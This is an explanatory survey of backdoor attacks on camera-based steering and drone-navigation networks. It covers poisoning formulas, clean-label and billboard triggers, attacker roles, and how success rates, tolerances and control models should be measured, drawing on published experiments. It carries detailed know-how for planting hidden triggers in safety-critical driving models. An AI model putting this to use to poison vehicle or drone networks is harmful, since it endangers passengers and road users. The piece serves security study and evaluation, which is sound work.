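# Backdoors in vision-based driving and drone navigation networks: triggers, architectures and what explains the differences

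## What is a backdoor in a steering network, and how is its success measured?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a neural network learns during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, object or event. Without the trigger, the network performs about as well as an untampered one. In a network that steers a car or drone from camera images, the hidden behaviour might be a hard right turn whenever a small bright square appears in the corner of the image. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations to 2017. Most of the research they review concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A steering network instead outputs a number on a continuous scale. A triggered output can land near the attacker's target without hitting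 it, so researchers have to decide how close it must be to count as a success.

### Two end-to-end designs

*Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) divides driving systems into modular and end-to-end ones. A modular system has separate parts for locating the car, recognising objects, predicting how others will move, planning and control. An end-to-end system uses one network, or a small group of them, to turn sensor input into driving decisions. Engineers often train such networks to imitate human drivers. They record the sensor data and the driver's action at each moment, then train the network to give the same action for the same input. In the plain supervised form of this training, called behavioural cloning, the driver's recorded action is the label, so anyone who can alter the recording can alter what the network learns.

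The standard small example is the network NVIDIA trained for its DAVE-2 system, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). It takes a single frame from a front-facing camera and produces one steering value. The network has nine layers, the first of which rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record where each filter matches. After training, the early convolutional layers responded to the outlines of the road, although nobody had labelled any outlines. The last three are dense layers, in which every unit receives all the values from the previous layer, and they reduce the filter maps to a single number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

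Strictly, that number is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, rather than a steering angle. The inverse is easier to work with because a car going straight has an infinite turning radius, while 1/r is zero on a straight line, negative to the left and positive to the right. Training minimises the mean squared error between the network's value and the human driver's. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016 and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane. They raised the share of curves in the data because a network trained on ordinary driving is biased towards going straight. They also added artificially shifted and rotated views, each with a computed steering value that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

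*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) uses the name PilotNet for the same nine-layer design, but the name has since been used for other designs too. The version that Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* outputs lane boundaries and a whole trajectory, which a separate controller then follows. Security researchers have mostly used networks closer to the 2016 design, though not always the original. The variant that Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) attacked in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* has five dense layers instead of three, outputs an angle in radians, and has about 2.1 million parameters, more than eight times the original count. Two papers that report results for "the NVIDIA network" may therefore have tested rather different networks.

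Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) designed DroNet, the drone counterpart, to be small enough to steer a drone through city streets in real time. It has about 320,000 parameters. It takes one grey image of 200 by 200 pixels and passes it through an eight-layer residual network, a convolutional design in which shortcuts add each block's input to its output. The network splits into two branches only at the end. One outputs a steering value between −1 and 1, and the other outputs a probability of collision, which Loquercio and colleagues concede is not a probability in the strict sense.

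The two branches learn from different pictures. Steering comes from car footage that the education company Udacity released, and collision from about 32,000 frames that the team filmed from the handlebars of a bicycle and labelled by hand, 0 when an obstacle was far off and 1 when it was very close. The training loss adds the two errors with a weight that changes over time:

$$L = L_{\text{steer}} + \max\left(0,\; 1 - e^{-(\text{epoch}-10)/10}\right) L_{\text{coll}}$$

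The collision error has zero weight for the first ten passes through the data, after which its weight rises towards 1. This delay is meant to keep the steering error, which produces much larger corrections early on, from dominating training at the expense of the collision task.

A simple rule turns the outputs into flight. If $p_k$ is the collision probability at frame $k$ and $V_{\max}$ the top speed, the commanded forward speed is

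$$v_k = 0.3\, v_{k-1} + 0.7\,(1 - p_k)\, V_{\max}$$

so a drone at full speed whose network suddenly outputs $p = 1$ receives a command for 30% of top speed after one frame and 9% after two. A backdoor in DroNet could aim at either branch. Forcing the collision output to 1 would stop the drone in open air, and forcing it to 0 would send it at full speed towards an obstacle.

Researchers still build on DroNet. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) trains a descendant of it, with the same two outputs, for palm-sized drones. Neither DroNet nor the 2016 NVIDIA network receives the vehicle's speed, a route command or any earlier frame, so they are a simple baseline for comparison with networks that receive these inputs.

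### How poisoning plants the behaviour

The usual way to create a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. The attacker first chooses a trigger and a rule, written $A(x)$, for putting it into an image $x$. Guo and colleagues give a formula that covers a good many triggers at once. Where the trigger pattern $v$ is to appear,

$$A(x) = \lambda v + (1-\lambda)\, x$$

and elsewhere the image stays as it was. With $\lambda = 1$ the pattern simply replaces the pixels beneath it, like a sticker. With a small $\lambda$ it becomes a faint overlay that a person may miss. Other triggers do not fit the formula at all. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) the trigger is an event, other vehicles driving along particular paths near the victim, with no alteration of pixels by the attacker.

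Next the attacker applies $A$ to some of the training images and replaces their recorded actions with a target output $y_T$, say a steering angle of 0.8 radians. The share of such samples in the whole training set is the poisoning rate. Then somebody trains the network in the ordinary way. The loss now has two parts,

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f(A(x_j)),\, y_T\big)$$

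where $f$ is the network and $\ell$ the error on one sample, and nothing in the training procedure tells the parts apart. The network lowers the first sum by learning to drive and the second by learning that the trigger goes with the target. The second lesson is probably the easier one, since the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image and predicts the label perfectly, which no feature of a real road does. If both succeed, the result is what Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, take as the definition of a backdoor in a network with continuous output: $f(x) = y$ on ordinary images and $f(A(x)) = y_T$ on triggered ones.

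Planting a backdoor in a classifier can take very little poisoned data. Guo and colleagues review an early attack on handwritten digit recognition that used a poisoning rate of 10%. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.17%. Another early attack, on face recognition, used a pair of glasses as the trigger and passed 90% success with a poisoning rate of about 0.01%. It is less clear whether steering networks are as easy to poison. Costales and colleagues made triggered copies of 20% of the samples when they attacked a classifier of PDF files, but went up to 50% for their steering network because that worked much better in preliminary tests. This is at most a hint that networks with continuous outputs need more poisoned data, since it is a single observation from an attack limited to changing a few of the network's weights.

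The poisoning rate depends on whether triggered samples replace clean ones or are added to them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), the attacker modifies existing samples in place, so tampering with half of them gives a rate of 50%. Costales and colleagues instead added triggered copies to the clean originals. With that method, copies of half the data make up a third of the enlarged set.

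The target can also vary with the input image. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a study of networks that trace lane markings, the attackers altered the lane annotation of each triggered image, so the false answer depended on the scene. For such attacks, $y_T$ becomes $y_T(x)$ in the formulas and nothing else changes.

All of this assumes that the attacker can change labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the images but not the recorded actions. Against a classifier, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The nearest equivalent in steering would be to add it only to frames in which the driver turned hard right. The trigger would then appear with right turns in the training data, and the network might come to rely on it as a cue to turn right. Du and colleagues adapted one clean-label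 attack from classifiers to two related tasks with continuous outputs, estimating gaze direction and head pose, so the approach is not limited to classification.

The method would probably face two problems in driving, though both are inferences from how the method works. The network can already predict the driver's turn from the bend in the road, so it would learn to rely on the trigger less than if the label were false. Sharp turns are also scarce in ordinary driving data, which limits how many frames the attacker can use. A training set with extra curves, like NVIDIA's, would raise that limit.

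A clean-label attack helps conceal tampering. Guo and colleagues expect anyone inspecting the training set to spot a mislabelled image easily. That is surely true of a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but less obviously true of an image with the wrong steering value. NVIDIA's own training set contains shifted and rotated views with computed steering corrections, so in that set, a steering value that does not fit the visible road does not prove tampering.

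### Who could plant one

Guo and colleagues sort attackers by how much of the training they control. Someone who trains the network on the user's behalf controls everything, including the data, labels, loss function and settings. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) attributes the success rates near 100% that are common in such cases to this control. A data supplier can only contribute tampered images or leave them on the internet for somebody to collect, while another party runs the training and may inspect the data first.

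For image classifiers, the buyer of the data may also label it, which limits a malicious supplier to a clean-label attack. In behavioural cloning, a supplier of driving logs would normally provide images and actions together. NVIDIA's labels, for example, came straight from the car's internal network during recording. A data supplier can therefore probably tamper with both, and the restriction to clean labels matters mainly when somebody checks the labels. With DroNet, a supplier who provided only the bicycle footage could falsify labels for the collision branch but not for steering.

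In a third route, the attacker publishes a network that already contains the backdoor, and the user downloads it and perhaps trains it a little further. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) studies this case. Driving and drone researchers also share and reuse trained networks. The *DroNet* project page offers the trained weights that its makers used in their real flights, and Costales and colleagues began their steering experiment with a public copy of the NVIDIA design that another group had trained.

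For their own attack, Costales and colleagues assume an attacker who fits none of these roles. This attacker can already run code on the vehicle's computer and overwrites a few of the network's weights in memory while the network runs, using poisoned data only to calculate the new values. The experiment is good evidence that a steering network can contain a backdoor and still drive normally. It is much weaker evidence that a data supplier could plant one, because a supplier cannot set the weights directly and depends on ordinary training to produce them.

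All these attackers differ from one who leaves the network unchanged and computes an image change that fools it. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) attacked trained steering networks this way, and on one of them a small change to the pixels altered every prediction of left, straight or right. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes two earlier attacks of this kind on the public DroNet network, which push its outputs as far as possible from the truth. These attacks are untargeted, meaning that the attacker does not choose the resulting output and might even improve it by accident. The same paper then introduces a targeted version, in which printed patches pull the output of a drone's network towards a value the attacker chooses.

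Perturbation and backdoor attacks differ in when the attacker chooses the pattern. In a perturbation attack, the attacker fits a pattern to an already trained network, usually with full knowledge of its weights. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the pattern first and training teaches the network to respond to it, so the attacker needs access during training and afterwards only a way to show the trigger to the camera. Some attacks combine the two. Guo and colleagues describe a backdoor whose trigger is a computed perturbation that already pushed an unpoisoned network towards the target. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports that classifiers trained on entirely clean data have patterns that reliably make them err, in much the same forms as deliberate triggers. Misbehaviour on triggered images is therefore not enough to show that a network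 was poisoned.

### Measuring success on a continuous output

For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of test images from outside the target class that the network assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) still uses this formula. It also works for DroNet's collision branch, given a probability threshold above which the output counts as "collision". A steering value almost never equals the target exactly, so the formula needs a tolerance for steering.

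Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the test images and $y_i$ the correct output for $x_i$. Three quantities then describe a backdoored network $f$. The clean error is its average distance from the correct output on images without the trigger:

$$\text{clean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(x_i) - y_i \right|$$

The attack error is the average distance from the attacker's target on images with the trigger, and a low value means a strong attack:

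$$\text{attack error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(A(x_i)) - y_T \right|$$

Du and colleagues introduced this measure as the counterpart, for continuous outputs, of the success rate. The attack success rate at tolerance $\tau$ is the share of triggered images whose output falls within $\tau$ of the target:

$$\text{ASR}_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\, \#\left\{\, i : \left| f(A(x_i)) - y_T \right| \le \tau \,\right\}$$

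*Stop-and-Go* (2020) studies networks that set a vehicle's acceleration from sensor readings rather than camera images. It defines the attacker's goal in nearly the same way, requiring the probability of a miss larger than a small tolerance to be below some small value. This means the success rate at a stated tolerance must be above a stated level.

An invented example shows how much the two attack measures can differ. Suppose the target is 0.8 rad and the network gives these outputs on four triggered images.

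| Output (rad) | Distance from target | Within 0.1? | Within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| 0.82 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| 0.78 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | no | no |

The attack success rate is 75% at a tolerance of 0.1 rad and 0% at 0.01 rad, even though the network and the images are the same. A reader who saw only these percentages could easily think that one attack was very effective and another had failed. The attack error doesn't depend on the tolerance, so it is (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.30)/4 = 0.0975 rad in both cases.

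Tolerances in real studies can be far wider than either of these. Costales and colleagues used 30 degrees, or 0.52 rad, with the same target of 0.8 rad. Any output above 0.28 rad, about 16 degrees, then counts as a success, including all four invented outputs. Their choice of tolerance was unrelated to the attack. The earlier work that supplied the network claimed over 99% accuracy without naming a threshold, and 30 degrees gave comparable accuracy.

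The attack error also has a weakness, because attacks that behave differently can have the same error. In the example, the single bad miss accounts for more than three quarters of it. A different network that output 0.7025 rad on all four images would have the same attack error, 0.0975 rad, but a success rate of 100% at the 0.1 tolerance. An attack that usually works but sometimes fails badly poses a different danger to a car than one that is always slightly off.

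The two measures do have an exact relation, if one knows the success rate at every tolerance:

$$\text{attack error} = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \text{ASR}_\tau\right) d\tau$$

In the example, the failure share is 1 up to a tolerance of 0.02, then 0.5 up to 0.05, then 0.25 up to 0.30, and the area under those steps is 0.02 + 0.015 + 0.0625 = 0.0975. A plot of success against tolerance would therefore give both the success rate and the attack error, and researchers would not have to agree on one tolerance. Readers cannot recover the attack error from a success rate at a single tolerance, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

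Measuring an attack on a network that outputs a path requires a distance between paths. Work on trajectory prediction, the related task of forecasting where road users will go, commonly uses two such distances. The average displacement error is the mean gap in metres between two paths over all their points, and the final displacement error is the gap at the last point. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* instead reports how many degrees the trigger rotates the detected lane, which was 18.5 degrees for the most resistant of its four networks. A large rotation from the true lane shows that the trigger does harm, but not how closely the network's output matches the attacker's target.

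Clean error also needs a baseline for comparison. Loquercio and colleagues report that DroNet has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error, which weights large misses more heavily than a plain average does) of 0.109 on its steering test. A baseline that always predicts "straight ahead" has an error of 0.2129, only about twice as large, because most of the road is nearly straight. A backdoored network could therefore handle sharp bends noticeably worse while its average error rose only modestly. A wide tolerance hides even more. Under the 30-degree criterion, a network that was 20 degrees off on every frame would have perfect clean accuracy.

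### Base rates and control models

Part of a 75% success rate may not be due to the backdoor, because the target output also occurs in ordinary driving. If the target is "slight right" and a third of the test frames show right-hand bends, an untampered network will produce the target on about a third of the frames.

Loquercio and colleagues found that a dummy model that always answers "no collision" is correct on 75.6% of the test images for DroNet's collision branch. An attacker whose target was "no collision" could therefore claim a success rate of roughly three quarters on the full test set without any backdoor. Classifier studies avoid this problem by excluding images of the target class. Steering studies can do the same by excluding frames whose correct output is already within the tolerance of the target, or they can measure how often the network hits the target without the trigger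 and subtract that rate.

A trigger can also change the output of a network that has no backdoor. A bright square covers part of the road and a warp shifts the lane edges, so an untampered network may respond to either, occasionally in the attacker's direction. To measure this effect, researchers can train a control model with the same architecture and training method on clean data, and test it on the same triggered images. *BadNL* (2020), which studies text classifiers, defines its backdoored model alongside a clean reference model of this kind.

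Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a backdoored network hits the target on 150 of 200 triggered images (75%) and on 60 of the same images without the trigger (30%). A control model scores 35% with the trigger and 30% without it. The trigger raises the backdoored network's score by 45 percentage points, but it also raises the control's by 5 because it disturbs any network, so the backdoor accounts for 40 points. Subtracting the control's score on triggered images directly gives the same result, 75 − 35 = 40. The base rate should not be subtracted as well, because the control's 35% already includes it.

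Costales and colleagues found that their steering network met the attack's success criterion on 33.16% of triggered images before they changed any weights. They interpreted this as the network turning right about a third of the time. Their attack raised the rate to almost 100%, so it added just under 67 percentage points, which is still a very large effect. A weaker attack that reached 50% on the same test would have added only about 17 points, but the 50% figure alone would not show this. The wide tolerance partly explains the high starting rate, since a narrower one could only lower that rate or leave it unchanged.

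Attack error needs the same correction, with the control model's distance from the target as the baseline. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), a model backdoored with one braking-based trigger at a poisoning rate of 10% predicted paths that were on average 6.4 metres from the attacker's target path. A control model trained without the trigger was only about 2 metres further away.

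To measure how a backdoor affects normal driving, the attacked network must be compared with a control that has had comparable training. Costales and colleagues noticed that their steering network sometimes drove better on clean images after the attack than before it. Retraining it on clean data alone brought the same improvement, so the gain came from the extra training. If they had compared the attacked network only with the one they downloaded, the backdoor would have appeared to improve driving.

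A further check is whether objects resembling the trigger also set off the backdoor. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks driving systems that first predict the coming video frames and then plan a path from them. Its trigger, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, produced the target behaviour in 86.2% of tests. A rider in blue clothing, placed in matching scenes, did so in 24.6%, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. The gap shows that the system responds to this particular rider and not to just anything yellow or on two wheels. The rates for the look-alikes may be this high because similar objects sometimes activate the backdoor, or because the target behaviour is fairly common in such scenes anyway. Telling which requires running a cleanly trained system on the same scenes.

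## How reliably do visible triggers take over a driving network?

A small patch pasted into the same corner of every triggered image takes over a driving network almost every time. There is less evidence about real objects used as triggers, and even less about how precisely a visible trigger can set a steering angle. The best-controlled experiment with poisoned training data used a racing game with only five actions. Tests on networks that output angles or paths have mostly used measures too coarse to show how close the output came to the attacker's target.

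### Why a constant patch is easy to learn

A red square of three by three pixels in the top-left corner has the same nine pixel values in every frame, while the road looks different each time. A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, so one filter tuned to strong red produces a large value in that corner when the patch is there and a small value when it isn't. A threshold on that value separates triggered images from clean ones, whereas following a road takes many filters working together. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from enlarging a patch beyond a few pixels and gave much the same reason, that the early layers could already distinguish the smaller patch.

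The trigger can be a complex pattern as long as it stays the same. Kalra and colleagues also tried a patch of random noise, which they generated once and reused on every poisoned frame. They expected fresh noise in each frame to be much less likely to plant a backdoor, since the network would have no fixed pattern to memorise.

After detecting the patch, the network must turn that detection into the target output. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) found in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that a few internal units can do this in a face-recognition network. Their method selects a unit, computes the patch that excites it most, and retrains the later layers so that this unit pushes the output to the target. The activation of one easily excited unit rose from 0 to 107 when its patch appeared, and the attack succeeded on 91.6% of images. The success rate was only 47.4% with a randomly chosen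 unit that did not respond to its patch.

Compact triggers also work better. In the same face network, the attack succeeded 86.8% of the time with a square and 95.5% with a small logo, but only 59.1% with a watermark spread across the image. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to pooling, in which a layer keeps only the strongest response from each small region. A thin, spread-out pattern is less likely to produce the strongest response in any region.

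Liu and colleagues thought an arbitrary logo would hardly work as a trigger because it changes many units slightly and none strongly. That may be true only in their setting, where they had to retrain a large network without its original training data. Costales and colleagues later used an arbitrary patch on a much smaller steering network and changed 100 weights in a single layer, the eighth of ten. The attack had a success rate above 90%, and clean accuracy fell by at most five percentage points. The earlier layers evidently already responded to the patch, so the attack only had to connect that response to the output.

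### The first steering experiments

One of the five networks Liu and colleagues attacked in 2018 steered a car around a track in a Udacity simulator. The trigger was a roadside billboard showing a special image, and they retrained the network to turn slightly right whenever the billboard was in view. Steering values in this simulator run from −1 to 1. Without the billboard, the squared error against the correct steering was 0.018 both before and after the attack. With the billboard, it was 0.393, and the car turned right at the billboards until it left the track.

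This test was harder in one respect than pasting a patch into recorded images, because the billboard stood in the simulated scene, so its size and position in the image changed as the car approached. However, the measurement only compares the output with the correct steering, so it shows that the car steered wrongly but not that it steered as the attacker wanted.

Liu and colleagues call the figure a sum of squared errors. If it is instead an average per frame, the typical error is about 0.63, the square root of 0.393, which seems too large for a slight right turn. The car may have already drifted off its line, so that the correct steering was a sharp left. They also report no control measurement of the original network's error when driving past the same billboards, so some of the increase could come from the unfamiliar object rather than the backdoor. However, a roadside sign alone is unlikely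 to raise the error more than twentyfold.

In 2020, Costales and colleagues used recorded images from Udacity's public driving data, 33,808 for training and 5,614 for testing. Their trigger was a fixed pattern of 64 pixels, or 0.64% of a 100 by 100 image, placed in the upper-left corner to interfere less with the view of the road. The attack used copies of half the data with the trigger added, and its target was a steering angle of 0.8 rad.

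Changing ten weights in each layer, or about 100 of 2.1 million in total, raised the attack's success rate from about a third to 99.73%. Changing a thousand weights per layer raised it to 100%. With a thousand weights per layer but only 1% of the training images, about 340 pictures, the attack still succeeded 99.61% of the time.

With a tolerance of 30 degrees, these rates are less informative about precision. Suppose the backdoor merely added 0.8 rad to whatever the network would have steered anyway. If $g(x)$ is the normal output, the distance from the target is

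$$\left| \big(g(x) + 0.8\big) - 0.8 \right| = |g(x)|$$

so the attack would count as a success on every frame where the normal steering was within 30 degrees of straight ahead. A backdoor that only shifts the steering, leaving the network still responsive to bends, could score almost as well as one that overrides the road completely. The training labels favour a complete override, since every triggered copy has the same target. The published success rates can't confirm that the network learned one.

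### Billboards tied to traffic lights

An attacker can also plant a visible trigger without editing the data files. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) considered a car company that retrains its network on images from a new town, where the attacker controls electronic billboards near the traffic lights. During data collection, the billboards show a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. Human labellers record the true state of each light, so every label is correct. Once the cars are in service, the attacker changes which animal appears with each colour.

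Patel and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to test an 18-layer residual network that classifies traffic lights, a task related to steering. After training in one town, the network classified 99.57% of that town's test images correctly but only 65.51% of those from a second town, which gave a reason to retrain it. A version retrained on clean data reached 98.25% in the second town, even though the test images contained billboards. This control shows that the billboards did no harm to a network that had not learned to rely on them.

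Accuracy fell steadily as the attacker controlled more of the second town's 37 lights during training.

| Lights with a billboard in training | Accuracy after the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.25% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 18 | 62% |
| 37 | 33.89% |

The switch gives every colour a wrong animal, so a network that relied only on the billboards would have scored 0%. With a billboard at every light, the network was still right about a third of the time. Random guessing among three colours would give a similar score, but here the result shows that the true signal kept some influence. It kept much more when only half the lights were poisoned.

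The learned association carried over to other junctions. When the billboards stood at different lights in the test than in training, accuracy still fell to 85% with three poisoned lights and 63% with 18. Moving each billboard by a few metres made little difference. A visible trigger evidently doesn't have to appear at the same place in the image, although this attack never approached the near-total control that researchers have achieved with pasted patches. Part of the reason may be that a billboard's size and angle vary from frame to frame, and that the traffic light remains in view as an almost perfectly reliable competing cue.

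### Poisoned demonstrations in a racing game

Kalra and colleagues tested the simplest threat to behavioural cloning, a malicious data supplier, which neither early steering experiment tested. They used the Car Racing game from OpenAI's Gym collection. Their network had three convolutional layers with pooling, followed by three dense layers. It took a 96-by-96-pixel colour image and chose one of five actions: do nothing, gas, left, right or brake. The demonstrations came from a program that had already learned to play by trial and error.

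Kalra and colleagues used a clean-label attack, putting a three-by-three patch in the top-left corner of 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator pressed the gas and leaving all the actions unchanged. The patched frames made up 2.31% of the dataset, which implies that gas accounted for about 46% of the recorded actions. Their "control rate" is how often the trained network chose gas when the patch was present. The main results are averages over ten training runs.

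| Patch | Control rate | Mean reward without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.80% | 841 |
| Red | 96.45% | 839 |
| Noise | 80.35% | 837 |

The reward, which is the game's own score, hardly changed, so anyone who evaluated the poisoned network by letting it drive would have seen nothing wrong. The network chose gas on 30.80% of frames without a patch, so the red patch added about 66 percentage points and the noise patch about 50. Assuming that neither patch ever turned a gas frame into something else, the red patch changed the action to gas on about 95% of the frames where the network would otherwise have chosen another action, and the noise patch did so on about 72%.

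The exact values vary within the paper. A second table in its appendix lists 97.86% for red, 85.07% for noise and a base of 22.33%, and the main text rounds the red patch up to about 100%. These differences don't change the ranking, but a gap of two or three points between triggers in this experiment means little. The appendix also includes a patch that brightened the pixels beneath it by a fixed amount, with a control rate of 88.13%.

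Poisoning more frames closed the gap between triggers. The noise patch came close to full control when it appeared in 20 to 25% of the gas frames, roughly 9 to 12% of all the data. Size mattered less, since with 5% of gas frames poisoned, patches larger than about five by five pixels gave no more control. Kalra and colleagues found the same with 20% poisoned. They suspect that repetition matters more than size because each further occurrence strengthens the association between the patch and the action.

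The attack does become noticeable at high poisoning rates. The reward stayed roughly stable until the patch appeared in 70 to 80% of the gas frames, then dropped sharply, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A simpler explanation for the collapse is that at 100%, the training data contains no frames where the driver accelerated without the patch, so the network doesn't learn to press the gas on a clean track.

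### From five actions to a steering angle

The racing experiment is good evidence that a data supplier could plant a backdoor in a network trained by behavioural cloning, using few poisoned frames and no false labels. It includes a base rate and repeated training runs, which many attack studies lack. It also partly eases the concern that a clean-label trigger would be too weak because the network can already predict the driver's action from the road.

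However, gas may be an unusually easy target. A single image often doesn't show whether a driver would accelerate or coast, so the patch supplies information that the road does not. Gas was also common in the demonstrations, and neither advantage would apply to sharp turns.

Choosing among five actions also makes it easier for the attack to succeed. The network scores each action, and the trigger only has to give gas the highest score. When gas and coasting are nearly tied, a small change in the scores can switch the action completely. If the network outputs a steering angle instead, a small change in the output changes the steering only slightly.

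This matters most for clean-label attacks. Suppose an attacker puts the patch only on frames where the driver steered between 0.3 and 0.6 rad to the right. Those frames don't show the network how to steer when the patch appears on a left-hand bend. The network could learn to steer about 0.45 rad to the right whenever the patch appears, or to add a little to whatever steering the road requires, and both would fit the training data well. An attacker who can change labels can rule out the second possibility by giving triggered images from every kind of road the same target. The five-action result therefore can't be carried over to continuous steering as a percentage. A test would need to apply the same clean-label method to recorded steering angles and report the attack error separately for left bends, straights and right bends.

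The game is also far simpler than real driving. It shows the track from above, with no traffic, and the patch always occupies the same pixels. Pressing the gas on a straight may do no harm, and Kalra and colleagues found that the damage depended heavily on when the trigger appeared.

### A red square in a network that predicts a path

Paths are closer to what current driving networks produce, and attacks on networks that predict them look weaker, at least in the reported results. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that predicts 17 points along the car's future path from one camera image. In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the network on its own images and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them. Nobody else sees the images, so an attacker who controls a few cars can poison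 their data unobserved.

Their targeted attack does use an image trigger, a red square one tenth of the image's height, placed at random. For each triggered image, they bent the last five points of the recorded path to the right. Four of the 40 cars were malicious and poisoned 30% of their data, or 3% of all training images on average. The square's colour made no difference, but the attack worked less well when the square's height fell to about 5% of the image's. The attack could make the car turn, but attempts to make it go straight or zigzag failed. One likely reason it failed for going straight is that most recorded paths are already nearly straight, so the altered labels would barely differ from the true ones.

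The error against the true path was 3.19 on clean images and 3.52 on triggered ones, a rise of only about 10%. This measure probably understates the attack's effect. The error is averaged over all 17 points, but the attack altered only the five that lie more than 80 metres ahead. It is also averaged over the last ten rounds of training, and the backdoor may not have been equally strong in all of them. Finally, on frames where the network's clean prediction was too far left, a shift to the right brings the path closer to the true one.

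Garg and colleagues tried six defences on the server. Under one of them, the gap between clean and triggered error shrank to 0.06, but when they inspected the predicted paths, the trigger still produced the turn. The gap is therefore a poor measure of the attack, and the distance between the predicted path and the attacker's altered path would have been far more informative.

A heat map also showed which parts of a sample image influenced the attacked network. The main influence moved from the road to the corner where the square appeared. This is consistent with a few patch-sensitive features dominating the output, but it is only one image. In a more realistic trial, a person stood by a road in Singapore and held up the pattern on a computer screen, and the predicted path swung right. The comparison image was the same scene with the person edited out, which also removed the pattern, so the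 trial can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of a pedestrian. A third photograph, of the same person holding a blank screen, would have done so.

### Objects in the scene

An attacker must already have broken into a car to paste pixels into its camera feed, so triggers that can be placed in the street are more worrying. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* rejects pixel patches for this reason and uses the movements of other cars as triggers instead. Physical triggers have worked outside simulation in lane detection, where *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* includes tests on real roads with two vehicles.

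Recent work has turned to triggers that belong in a street scene. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% success with graffiti on buildings at a poisoning rate of 10%. However, the trigger also requires a change of language in the text prompt, so the figure does not measure the effect of the graffiti alone.

*BadDreamer* comes closer to testing a visible trigger on a camera-based path planner. Its trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, sized and positioned to suit each scene, so it varies far more than a pasted square. The attackers inserted the rider into 5% of the training clips but left the following frames unchanged, so the video predictor learned that the rider soon vanishes. They altered no recorded paths, and the path planner trained on clean data.

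In tests where the rider was visible in all four input frames, the predicted video showed no rider 92.5% of the time. The planner continued ahead when it should have slowed or stopped 90.3% of the time, and both failures occurred together in 86.2% of tests, the success rate given earlier. If all three rates come from the same set of tests, the planner also drove on in more than half of the tests where the rider stayed in the predicted video (4.1% of all tests, out of 7.5%). Either the attack corrupted the internal features the planner uses even where the decoded picture looked right, or this planner often fails to slow for a rider anyway. In the second case, a noticeable share of the 90.3% would not be due to the backdoor.

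## Can a trigger that people cannot see do the same?

Triggers that people cannot see can also work on stored images. Networks that estimate where a person is looking learn some hidden triggers at least as precisely as they learn a red patch, and image classifiers can respond to changes of about one brightness level out of 255. Gaze estimation has a continuous output, as steering does, but it is not a driving task. A pattern that works in an image file may also be lost between a vehicle's camera and its network. Lane-detection researchers have therefore tried visible triggers that look as if they belong on the road.

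### Four ways to hide a trigger

The simplest method blends a faint pattern $v$ into the whole image $x$. The triggered image is $x' = \lambda v + (1-\lambda)\,x$, the same formula as for a sticker but with a small $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, no pixel changes by more than about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. A similar method adds a regular pattern, such as a gradual ramp in brightness or a fine wave.

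A patch changes a few pixels a lot, while a faint overlay changes each pixel by less than neighbouring parts of the scene typically differ. The network can detect the overlay if its filters add up this weak evidence over a large area. The total can still be considerable. For example, a wave that changes brightness by at most 5 levels across a 224 by 224 image has about a sixth of the total squared change of a 20 by 20 patch that alters every pixel by 100 levels.

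Warping moves pixels instead of recolouring them:

$$x'(p) = x\big(p + d(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is a position in the image and $d(p)$ is a small displacement that varies smoothly from place to place. The displacement doesn't change how plain sky looks, but it bends edges slightly. The network never receives the original image for comparison, so it has to learn that a particular set of small bends occurs together. That is probably harder on a road than on a face, because lane edges also curve without a trigger, and the network must use those curves to steer.

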